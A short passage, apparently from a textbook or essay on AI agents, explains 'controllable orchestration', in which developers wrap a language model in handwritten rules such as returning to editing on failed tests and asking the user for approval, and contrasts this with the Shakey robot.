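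Developers can also put the model inside a program of handwritten rules. Arunkumar and colleagues report a shift towards "controllable orchestration", in which developers specify the permitted steps and the model makes decisions within them. For the calendar bug, the rules might be to return to editing if any test fails and to ask the user for approval if all the tests pass. The outer program is a reflex agent with state, even if the model inside it plans. This is roughly the reverse of Shakey, in which a planner chose the steps and small tables of rules carried them out.
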